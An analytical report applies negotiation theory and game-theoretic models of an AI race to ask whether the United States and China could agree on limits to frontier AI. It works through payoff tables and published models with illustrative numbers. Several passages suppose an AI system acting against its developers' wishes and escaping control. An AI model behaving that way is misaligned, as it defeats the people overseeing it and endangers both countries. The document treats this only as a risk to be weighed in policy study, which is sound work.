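# The zone of possible agreement between the United States and China on frontier AI

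## What is a zone of possible agreement?

In negotiation theory, a zone of possible agreement is the set of terms that both sides prefer to no agreement. The set may contain many deals, a few, or none. For the United States and China, the question is whether the set contains any terms that limit frontier AI.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work to build their successors. A country races when it does that work faster or less cautiously than it would if its rival were not doing the same. Some researchers and officials fear that a race could end in loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes, they cannot stop it, and both countries are harmed. Others think this danger is remote and worry more about coming second. Discussions of a possible deal usually focus on the United States and China because their companies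 build most of the leading systems. Each country also has enough money, engineers and computing power to continue alone if the other stopped, so an agreement that left out either of them would limit very little.

### The zone in a simple sale

Every negotiator has some course to follow if the talks fail. The result a negotiator expects from that course is the no-agreement outcome. Its worth to the negotiator is the reservation value, the least that he or she will accept in a deal. Roger Fisher and William Ury popularized the idea of a fallback course in *Getting to Yes* (1981), calling it the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA. Think Insights' *The ZOPA Strategy* credits the term "zone of agreement" to Howard Raiffa, a Harvard decision theorist, in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982).

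CRInfo (2003), an online reference on conflict resolution, gives the example of a buyer who is offered a used car for $7,500 but can get a better one from another dealer for $6,500. This buyer will pay at most $6,500 for the first car (strictly a little less, since the other car is better). If we extend the example to a seller whose only other offer is $5,800 from a scrap dealer, any price between $5,800 and $6,500 leaves both better off than walking away, and the zone is $700 wide. If another customer has offered the seller $7,000, the seller's minimum is $500 above the buyer's maximum and no price suits both. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, calls this a negative bargaining range and notes that the two sides will not settle unless at least one side's reservation point (the buyer's maximum or the seller's minimum) changes. The seller's minimum would fall, for example, if the other customer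 lowered their offer, and a zone would open once it fell below $6,500.

The car buyer can walk away from the seller for good, but governments have to keep dealing with each other. Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, objects to the common description of the no-agreement outcome as an outside option independent of the other side, because many negotiators must continue to deal with each other whether or not they agree. He gives the example of the sole supplier of a part and the one customer whose profitable product depends on it. Such parties need to consider what a refusal would lead to for both of them. The least acceptable deal for each party is one that equals the expected value of everything that would follow a refusal.

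If Washington and Beijing sign no agreement on AI, the usual expectation is that they will keep racing, and each side's outcome will depend on how fast and how carefully the other develops AI. Each government therefore has to forecast its reservation value and can't look it up as a car buyer looks up a price. Sebenius adds that no-agreement outcomes often shift during a negotiation, as information, third parties or the underlying situation change, and a zone can open or close during the talks.

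### From buyers and sellers to states

The political scientist James Fearon applied this reasoning to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from the fact that wars are destructive and yet keep happening. If both sides know beforehand that fighting will bring them losses, some settlement should exist that gives each what it would expect to get from the war, without the losses. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from reaching that settlement, not just that each had something to gain by fighting.

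In his illustration, two states can agree on a split of $100 and keep it, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither should accept less than $30, and both do better than fighting under any split that gives each more than that. The zone is $40 wide, the total they would have spent on fighting.

The general version sets the whole stake at 1. Let p be the chance that state A wins, and let c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> be the costs of war to each side, measured against the value of the stake. War is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B. Both prefer peace for any share x going to A that satisfies

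p − c<sub>A</sub> < x < p + c<sub>B</sub>.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If A has a 70 percent chance of winning and each side's cost is 10 percent of the stake, a deal must give A between 60 and 80 percent of the stake. If A were stronger, the range would shift in A's favor but stay the same width. So in this model, an unequal balance of power does not by itself rule out a deal, though the weaker side may dislike its share.

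The result rests on three assumptions besides cost. First, there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, the leaders are risk-neutral or risk-averse, meaning they like a sure half of the stake at least as much as an even chance at all or nothing. Third, the stake can be divided finely enough that some actual settlement falls inside the range.

Fearon finds three possible reasons why rational states still fight. One is that states have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misstate it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent, so the two estimates added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had better intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved, but the Russians would have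 had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply told them this, and explaining its war plan would have ruined the plan.

States may also be unable to commit to a bargain that both prefer. Suppose in the $100 example that attacking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. Each side must now get at least $40 from peace to have no reason to strike, so the range of stable splits shrinks from $30–$70 to $40–$60. If the attacker's chance is 70 percent, each side needs $50 and the range closes. Both would still rather split the money than fight a war in which neither struck first, but neither can trust the other to keep to the split. A rising power creates a similar problem. It cannot commit today to ask for no more once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

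The remaining reason is an indivisible stake, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon finds this the least convincing of the three, because states can usually pay each other, take turns, or bring in other issues. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a form of commitment problem. Erik Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for conflict but not sufficient, so they explain little about why one crisis ended in war and another did not, which he considers close to random.

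### Is an AI race costly to both?

Fearon can assume that war harms both sides, which leaves room for a deal that both prefer to fighting. The same assumption is less safe for an AI race, because much of what a country does in one, such as building data centres, training engineers and selling better software, may be worth doing for its own sake. If so, those benefits shrink the zone of possible agreement and could eliminate it.

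In the $100 example, suppose racing also brings each side $15 in growth and military strength, on top of its even chance at the prize. The race is then worth $65 to each side, or $130 in total, so no split of the $100 would satisfy both. Game theorists call this deadlock. Fearon thinks scholars of war were wrong to suppose that rational states could be in deadlock. His reason is that war destroys things, which doesn't apply when a contest makes both sides richer.

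A zone of possible agreement exists as long as the two countries' costs of racing add up to more than zero, even if one of them gains from the race. If A gains $5 from racing and B loses $20, A needs at least $55 of the $100 and B needs at least $30, so both can accept a deal that gives A between $55 and $70. The country that loses more from the race would have to offer the other something to stop. This is possible in theory, but it depends on having something the other wants.

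The chance of losing control of frontier AI adds to the expected harm of a race for both countries. A government that takes this risk seriously will see the race as similar to war in Fearon's account, because stopping would save a surplus that the two sides could divide. A government that thinks the risk is small, and expects a large winner's advantage (the difference between coming first and coming second), may see no such surplus. Whether a zone exists for limits on frontier AI therefore depends on an open factual question about the technology, and on what each government believes the answer is.

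### Four ways to end up without a deal

Failed talks look much the same to outsiders whatever the cause, because the two governments sign nothing and blame each other. At least four different situations can produce this result.

A zone of possible agreement may not exist. If a car seller has a $7,000 offer from someone else and a buyer will pay at most $6,500, both are sensible to refuse a deal, and more meetings would waste their time. A deal becomes possible only if the outcome of not agreeing changes for one of them, or if they consider different terms.

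The parties may also misperceive a zone that exists. If both states in Fearon's example feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80 and rejects any split that gives it less, although at most one of them can be right. CRInfo describes a variant of the BATNA, the "estimated alternative to a negotiated agreement", because people base their decisions on what they think they could get elsewhere, which they often overestimate. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School lists two opposite mistakes: walking away from a deal that would have helped both sides, and reaching one that was unwise. A government that underestimates its prospects without a deal may sign terms it later regrets, so a signed agreement does not prove that a zone existed.

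In other cases both sides see the zone but also see that the terms would not hold. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise. The prospect of future dealings does little to restrain them, since the loser may not survive. Inspection and faster warning can help in such a case, while a more generous split may do nothing.

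Finally, two sides may fail to agree because nobody has found terms that both would accept. A contributor to Bendahmane and McDonald's *International Negotiation* (1984), the record of a State Department conference, recalls the Egyptian army that Israeli forces had surrounded at the end of the 1973 war. Food and medicine had to reach it along one road, which both governments wanted to control. Henry Kissinger worked out that Israel needed actual control, to keep weapons from getting through, while Egypt needed it to appear that Israel did not have control. He could then devise a formula that met both needs. In the same volume, Roger Fisher claims that Washington and Moscow were each wasting tens of billions of dollars a year on arms because they lacked the joint skill to reach the same level of security more cheaply. But they might have spent just as much because neither could trust the other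 to keep a cheaper bargain, and Fisher's figures do not show which explanation is right.

### A zone for which terms?

A zone of possible agreement exists for particular terms rather than for AI as a whole. A hotline for AI accidents costs almost nothing and may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, so both governments could easily prefer having one. A mutual pause, in which both stop developing more capable systems, would require each to give up whatever it expected to gain from those systems. There may be a zone for the hotline and none for the pause, and agreement on one is weak evidence about the other. In 1963, for example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union quickly agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground, after failing for years to agree on how to inspect a ban that included underground tests.

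The two sides can also combine terms. Suppose that, compared with no agreement, a pause is worth −10 to one side and +15 to the other. The first side would reject the pause alone. If the second side adds a trade concession worth −11 to itself and +12 to the first, the package is worth +2 to the first side and +4 to the second, so both should accept it. Diplomats call this linkage, and it is one reason Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, though he concedes that governments often find such trades hard to make.

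So far each side has asked only whether a deal leaves it better off. Rivals often ask in addition who gains more, because the other side may turn its larger gain against them later. This is the problem of relative gains. Joseph Grieco, a realist scholar of international relations, gave it a simple formula in 1988. If a state gains V from a deal, its partner gains W, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind, then the deal is worth

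V − k(W − V)

to that state. With k = 1, a deal that brings it 3 and its partner 8 is worth 3 − 5 = −2, and the state refuses an agreement that would have made it better off. A little algebra shows that the state will accept only if its own gain exceeds k/(1 + k) of its partner's, which for k = 1 means half. Concern about relative gains therefore cuts away the lopsided deals first and leaves the roughly equal ones standing. Over frontier AI the trouble is that the two governments may not agree on what equal would mean. The same ceiling on computing power gives up different things for a leader and for a follower.

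Governments also need support at home for any agreement they make. Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains both with foreign counterparts and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. He called the set of agreements that would win enough domestic support the "win-set". A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap, and this overlap may be much smaller than the set of deals the two leaders would accept if the choice were theirs alone. An American president needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. China's leaders face no independent legislature, but they still depend on the party elite, the armed forces and the ministries that would carry out the terms.

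Putnam observed, as Thomas Schelling had before him, that a negotiator who really is constrained by domestic opposition can often get better terms, because the other side has to offer a deal that can win approval in the negotiator's country. Each government therefore has a reason to exaggerate its domestic opposition, and its counterpart cannot easily tell whether a senator who opposes a deal would actually vote against it or is being quoted only to gain leverage.

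## Do models of the AI race leave room for a deal?

Most published models of an AI race between two countries leave room for a deal, meaning that both countries would be better off if both held back. But several get this result by assuming that neither country gives anything up when both hold back. If holding back does mean giving something up, the room for a deal can disappear.

In each model, both countries choose whether to hold back or race, and the modeller assigns each country a payoff for each of the four combinations. If the countries would race without an agreement, whether a zone of possible agreement exists for mutual restraint depends only on what each country gets when both hold back and what it gets when both race. The payoffs for racing alone and holding back alone determine how tempting it would be to break the agreement.

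### Three games

In the tables below, 4 is a country's best outcome and 1 is its worst. The first number in each cell is for the United States and the second is for China.

The most familiar game is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American policy research institute. Each country would most like to race alone, but would rather see both hold back than both race.

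| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States does better by racing (4 instead of 3), and if China races, the United States also does better by racing (2 instead of 1). China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2, when each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

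In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, each country's best outcome is for both to hold back, and its second best is to race alone. A country might rank them this way if it thought racing alone could end in disaster for itself as well as its rival.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the trust dilemma, each country wants to race only if the other is racing. Game theorists call an outcome stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one stable outcome, in which both countries race. The trust dilemma also has a second, in which both hold back, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

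In a deadlock, each country prefers a race to mutual restraint.

| Deadlock | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, both countries do better under mutual restraint than in a mutual race (a payoff of 3 rather than 2 in the first game, and 4 rather than 2 in the second), so both games have a zone of possible agreement. Only deadlock has no such zone, and if even one country has deadlock preferences, the two will not agree on restraint unless the other compensates it.

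If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as commentators often say to explain why a deal is impossible, then both countries would gain from a deal but neither could trust the other to keep it. If no limits could suit both sides, the race is a deadlock. Anyone who thinks so needs to explain why at least one government would turn down mutual restraint even if it were sure the other would comply.

Another common argument is that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Holding back alone ranks last in all three tables, so the warning could be right whichever game the countries are playing. But it doesn't show whether both countries would gain from a mutual moratorium.

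A model can also assume from the start that there is room for a deal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which studies how monitoring could support a pause, assumes that both countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better if both pause than if both race. Its results are about how to protect a zone of possible agreement and aren't evidence that one exists.

### The original model of the race

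Much of this work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

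A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance at

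s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two fully hostile teams and µ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. More information can make things worse. If the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to two-thirds, because a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front.

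In the first case, neither team gains anything from the risk it takes. Both cut safety by the same amount, so the more capable team wins, as it would if both were fully careful. Each team's expected payoff from the race is 0.25 (a 50% chance of winning times a 50% chance that the AI works), compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. The zone of possible agreement is therefore large, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could use agreements to move away from the dangerous equilibrium.

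However, the zone depends on how the model treats speed. In the model, precautions slow a team only relative to its rivals. If every team is careful, one of them still builds powerful AI, and it arrives no later. A government that expected great benefits from having AI sooner would count any delay against an agreement, but the model leaves this out.

Adding more teams usually raises the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models companies that must divide their resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all important tasks. Beyond a critical market size, the companies race for AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. But a government also counts military strength, tax revenue and harm to its citizens, so it might still find the same race worthwhile.

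### How bad must a loss of control be?

Roussel and colleagues adapt the 2013 model to two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They released the paper as a preprint in May 2026, without peer review. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

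One state, the leader, is ahead of the other, the follower, by a capability gap Δ. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing at W = 1 and as much as the winner at W = 0. C is the harm from losing control, relative to the value of a safe win. Both states suffer this harm, and it can be greater than 1. The last variable, σ, is technological uncertainty. When it is low, the stronger state almost always wins.

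In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses has a safety level of 1, while a state that races has a safety level of 0.85, meaning a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. They base the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, with over 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Getting from those answers to 15 percent takes some judgment.

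If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

If one races while the other pauses, the racer's odds of winning improve by a factor of exp(0.15/σ). The expected payoff to state i against state j is then

P(i wins) × [s<sub>i</sub> − (1 − s<sub>i</sub>)C] + P(i loses) × [s<sub>j</sub>(1 − W) − (1 − s<sub>j</sub>)C].

The first bracket is i's payoff from its own AI, which is either safe or catastrophic. The second is i's payoff from its rival's AI.

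To see how this works, take W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, and suppose that losing control would be exactly as bad as a safe win would be good (C = 1). The leader wins 73 percent of the time if both states behave alike. The formula gives these payoffs, with the leader's first:

| C = 1 | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.28, 0.44 |
| Leader races | 0.65, −0.06 | 0.47, 0.08 |

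The state leading the race has trust dilemma preferences, meaning that it would rather pause than race if the follower pauses (a payoff of 0.73 against 0.65). It will probably win anyway, and racing adds a risk of catastrophe. The follower has prisoner's dilemma preferences. If it races while the leader pauses, it can raise its chance of winning from 27 to 62 percent, which outweighs the added danger. The leader can anticipate this, so it races too. The leader's payoff is then 0.47 and the follower's is 0.08, compared with 0.73 and 0.27 if both had paused.

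A higher C eventually changes the follower's mind. A state sticks to a joint pause if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)] × Q − 1,

where s is the safety level of a racing state and Q is the chance that the other state wins when both behave alike. In the example, Q is 27 percent for the leader and 73 percent for the follower. The leader keeps to the pause if C is at least about 0.39, but the follower does so only if C is at least about 2.79. It has to think that losing control would be almost three times as bad as winning safely would be good.

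Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a mutual race, and the example stays there until C reaches 2.79. Between 2.79 and about 4.31 it is in Trust, where a joint pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above 4.31 it is in Safe Harmony, where only the joint pause is stable, because the leader would pause even if the follower raced, and the follower prefers to pause when the leader does. The fourth world, Subversion, requires a larger lead. With a gap of 0.2 and C between about 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races to overtake it.

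The pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. If W falls to 0.7 in the example, the follower's threshold drops from 2.79 to about 1.65. Doubling σ to 0.2 has a larger effect, lowering the threshold to about 1.19, because cutting corners then has less influence on who wins. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in their formula one of the two states always wins, so σ is better understood as how much luck affects which one does.

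They also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters by researchers, opinion polls and the government summits on AI safety in 2023 and 2024. These may show growing concern, but we can't tell from them whether either government puts C at 0.3 or at 3.

### A pause that costs nothing

The thresholds tell us when a pause would enforce itself, because neither state would want to break it. They don't tell us whether both states would prefer it to a race. For that, we need to subtract a state's payoff in a mutual race from its payoff in a mutual pause. Roussel and colleagues don't do this, but it follows directly from their formula. For a state whose chance of winning is P when both behave alike, the difference is

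(1 − s)[P + (1 − P)(1 − W) + C].

This is positive whenever C is zero or above, so both states prefer the joint pause whatever the size of the gap or the winner's advantage, even if losing control would do them no harm beyond the lost prize. At C = 1, the pause is worth an extra 0.26 to the leader and 0.19 to the follower. Roussel and colleagues describe a shared preference for a joint pause as a feature of the Trust world, but their formula produces it in all four worlds.

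The states in this model prefer a joint pause because it removes a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and they lose nothing by waiting. They keep all the benefits of the race, and the leader's chance of winning stays at 73 percent. This "pause" is closer to careful development with no downside than to a halt. The model would contain a zone of possible agreement whatever numbers we put in, so it can't be evidence that one exists.

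Small changes to the assumption can remove the zone of possible agreement. Suppose a pause lowers each state's payoff by 0.2, a fifth of the value of a safe win, through lost growth and delayed military uses. At C = 1, the leader still gains 0.06 from the agreement, but the follower now loses 0.01, so the zone for a plain pause disappears. At C = 2, the follower gains 0.34 before the 0.2 is subtracted, and the zone returns.

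Or suppose the pause involves no direct loss but gives the follower time to catch up completely. The leader's chance of winning falls to 50 percent, so the pause is worth 0.5 to it. Racing immediately is worth about 0.62 − 0.15C, which is more than 0.5 whenever C is below about 0.81. A leader that worries only moderately about losing control would refuse the pause unless the follower offered it something in return.

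### Returns before the finish

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race in which countries can also benefit before anyone wins. Each of the two countries chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Neither option is a halt, so any zone of possible agreement in the model is for a slower race.

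The simplest version has one round, and one of the countries is certain to develop AGI. The first to develop it gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than half. Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected prize. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c, and a trust dilemma (which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game) if it is less.

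For example, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the dividing line is c = 2. At c = 1, each country gets 6 if both stay at the baseline and 5 if both accelerate, but a country that accelerates alone gets 7. At c = 3, a country that accelerates alone gets only 5, so neither wants to accelerate if the other stays at the baseline.

In both cases, the gain from moving together from acceleration to the baseline is exactly c. The size of the prize doesn't affect this gain, because each country has an even chance of coming first either way. A bigger prize makes cheating more tempting, but it doesn't remove the zone. The zone depends on the assumption that speed adds to the shared danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it might not. In that case, c would be zero, and in this version neither country would gain from a joint slowdown.

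Their longer version has many rounds. In each round, there is a probability p that nobody develops AGI, and the countries then collect whatever their current systems earn and go on to the next round. Let g be the extra return that each country gets per round when both accelerate instead of both staying at the baseline. It follows from their payoff table that both prefer the baseline only if

c > g × p/(1 − p).

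The fraction p/(1 − p) is the expected number of rounds before the one in which AGI arrives. The right-hand side is therefore the total a country expects to give up while it waits. If c = 3, g = 0.5 and AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year, the countries expect four years of extra returns worth 2 in total, and a zone exists. If the annual chance is 10 percent, they expect nine years of returns worth 4.5, and the zone disappears. A government that thinks AGI is far off may prefer the race for its ordinary commercial and military gains, even if it agrees that the race will end dangerously.

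Abraham and colleagues say that longer timelines make cooperation easier. This is right if countries gain more in the meantime from the baseline pace of development than from accelerating, as they might if accidents from hasty development provoked a public backlash. Under that condition, Abraham and colleagues also show that countries could sustain cooperation by threatening to accelerate permanently after any breach. But if faster development brings better products and more revenue, which is why companies pursue it, longer timelines make an agreement harder.

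In the model, both countries keep accelerating if they share the view that the benefits of coming first outweigh the risks. If they both come to believe the opposite, their incentives can favor cooperation, provided each can check what the other is doing. The model gives both countries the same payoffs and beliefs, so it doesn't cover the case where only one of them is worried. It also gives AGI the same chance of arriving each round whether or not the countries accelerate. Acceleration therefore affects who gets there first but not when, so the model leaves out the possibility that holding back would delay AGI's benefits.

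*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a newer RAND paper, finds a zone of possible agreement even before it considers catastrophe. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. It then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each makes the competition worse, even repeated play, which can support cooperation in many other games. Cooperation becomes more likely only when the paper adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.

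The zone of possible agreement in Root's first game comes from the growth that the two countries lose to sabotage. They could recover this growth by agreeing not to sabotage each other's AI programs, while both still developed AI as fast as they liked. So the result supports a deal against sabotage more directly than a deal to limit frontier AI.

### What if winning is dangerous too?

The models so far mostly treat a safe victory as a good outcome for the winner. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if the usual reasons for racing are right, even the winner ends up in a dangerous position. They say the case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their survival first. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument.

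If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, a rival losing the race would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project finished. A system powerful enough to defeat another superpower's military would also be a mortal threat to its own country if it escaped control, and competition would leave less time to prevent this. Even if it stayed under control, it would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home. So Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which a state would want to develop superintelligence only if it expected its rival to do so.

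They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 to each state if both cooperate and 1 to each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the cooperator gets 0 (the printed table appears to swap these two, which would make cooperation the better choice whatever the rival did). With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. If mutual cooperation were worth only 3, the state would have to think that chance was better than even. They therefore argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

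But the numbers are illustrations, and the conclusion depends on them. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state that puts survival first still builds a superintelligence. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement would reverse that choice if it reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent, but not if it reduced it only to 15 percent.

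A more basic objection is that governments may not share the models' assumptions. If AI changes military power gradually, both coming second and the race itself are less frightening, so there is less to gain by stopping the race. Katzke and Futerman recognize this and limit their argument to superintelligence. They add that a superintelligence project would be separate from the civilian economy and therefore easier to give up. That is doubtful now that companies sell each generation of frontier systems while they build the next. Banning only the final step might sacrifice little, but a ban early enough to be safe could also stop systems that both countries want.

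A simpler argument that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma uses only one probability. Let q be the chance that a superintelligence escapes control, V the value of winning, and D the cost of a disaster to each country. If neither country builds it, both get 0. A country that builds it alone gets (1 − q)V − qD on average. This is negative if

q > V/(V + D),

and above that level neither country wants to build if the other holds back. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dividing line is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the line is 1 percent. The fear of losing the race has no effect on this threshold, because a country whose rival has stopped is in no danger of losing.

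This argument shows when a pause would be stable, but the same set-up can also produce a deadlock. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −2, a disaster is worth −90, and each country has an even chance if both race. The type of game then depends on q:

| Chance of disaster | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.0 | 0 | 2.1 | −3.8 | Deadlock |
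| 7% | 3.0 | 0 | −2.6 | −8.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | −5.0 | 0 | −10.1 | −15.2 | Trust dilemma |

A zone for a mutual halt opens when the chance of disaster reaches about 4.3 percent, well below the 10 percent at which the halt would be self-enforcing. Below 4.3 percent there is no zone, because the gain from winning is larger than the loss from coming second, so racing leaves a country better off on average. If losing were worth −10 instead, the two would cancel out and any chance of disaster above zero would create a zone. In this model, therefore, advocates of racing who stress how terrible it would be to come second strengthen the case that both countries would gain from a halt.

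The value of 0 for holding back is the weak point, because it assumes that after a halt both countries stay where they are and never get superintelligence. The pause in Roussel and colleagues' model has the opposite problem, since it delays nothing and gives up nothing. A real agreement would probably lose some benefits and postpone others until they were safer to pursue. If each country valued those later benefits at 3 today, both would prefer waiting together to racing, even at a 2 percent chance of disaster, and the deadlock in the first row would become a prisoner's dilemma.

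## How do beliefs about danger and about who is ahead change the answer?

Two governments can value the same race very differently, because each has to guess how likely the race is to end in disaster and how likely its own side is to win. Both guesses affect a government's reservation value. A government that thinks AI is fairly safe and expects to win will ask for a lot. If both governments think this way, there may be no terms both would accept.

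### Five cases

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan assigns illustrative payoffs to pausing and racing. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and full control over the most powerful AI is worth another 4, so a country that survives with half the control gets 3. A disaster destroys all of this value. The chance of disaster is 10 percent if both countries pause and 40 percent if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If each country gets half the control, a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each, and a mutual race is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. Gan notes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

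Suppose a deal can divide control in any proportion, for example by giving each country a share of the permitted computing power. A deal that gives a country the share a is worth

0.9(1 + 4a) − 0.2.

A race is worth

(1 − p)(1 + 4x) − 0.8,

where p is the chance of disaster that the country expects from the race and x is the share of control it expects to win. Setting the two equal gives the smallest share it will accept:

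a = [(1 − p)(1 + 4x) − 1.5]/3.6.

A zone of possible agreement exists if the smallest shares the two countries would accept add up to 1 or less. The five cases below are this report's own calculations from Gan's invented numbers, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. In each case, both countries have the same beliefs.

| Chance of disaster in a race | Share each expects to win | Cost of pausing | Value of the race to each | Smallest share each accepts | US shares that suit both |
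|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.92 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.2 | 1.72 | 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 15% | 50% | 0.2 | 1.75 | 0.29 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| 15% | 80% | 0.2 | 2.77 | 0.58 | None |
| 15% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.75 | 0.51 | None |

If both countries see a 40 percent chance of disaster and expect to win half the control, almost any split is better than racing. Greater optimism about winning or a lower estimate of the danger would each cut the width of the zone of possible agreement roughly in half. Either change alone leaves room for a deal, but both together leave none, because each country then demands 58 percent of the control and the demands add up to 116 percent.

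Two countries can't both have an 80 percent chance of winning, so at least one of them is wrong. If they learned that their chances were even, each would accept any share above 0.29, and there would be a zone of possible agreement. Their optimism prevents a deal, much as overconfidence did before the Russo-Japanese War in Fearon's account.

A deal can be out of reach even when neither country is wrong about the danger or about who is ahead. Suppose pausing sacrifices so much economic growth that it costs 1.0, whereas Gan assumes it costs less than racing. At a 15 percent chance of disaster, a deal makes each country only 5 percentage points safer than a race would, which is worth 0.15 to a country that expects half the control. With Gan's original costs, each country also saves 0.6 by not racing, which is most of the gain from the deal. If pausing costs 1.0, each country instead loses 0.2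 by not racing. That is more than the added safety is worth, so better information about who is ahead wouldn't make a deal possible.

A low estimate of the danger eliminates the zone of possible agreement if both sides are also optimistic about winning, or if delay would cause large losses. When the two countries expect an even race, the zone closes once the loss from pausing exceeds 0.5 + 3p, where p is the chance of disaster. This threshold is 0.95 when p is 15 percent and 1.7 when p is 40 percent.

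### When the two governments disagree

Optimism about winning matters less as the danger grows. If both governments put the chance of disaster above about 34 percent, there is some deal they would both accept, even if each is certain of total victory. If they put it at 15 percent, such a deal still exists as long as the shares they each expect to win add up to less than about 1.44.

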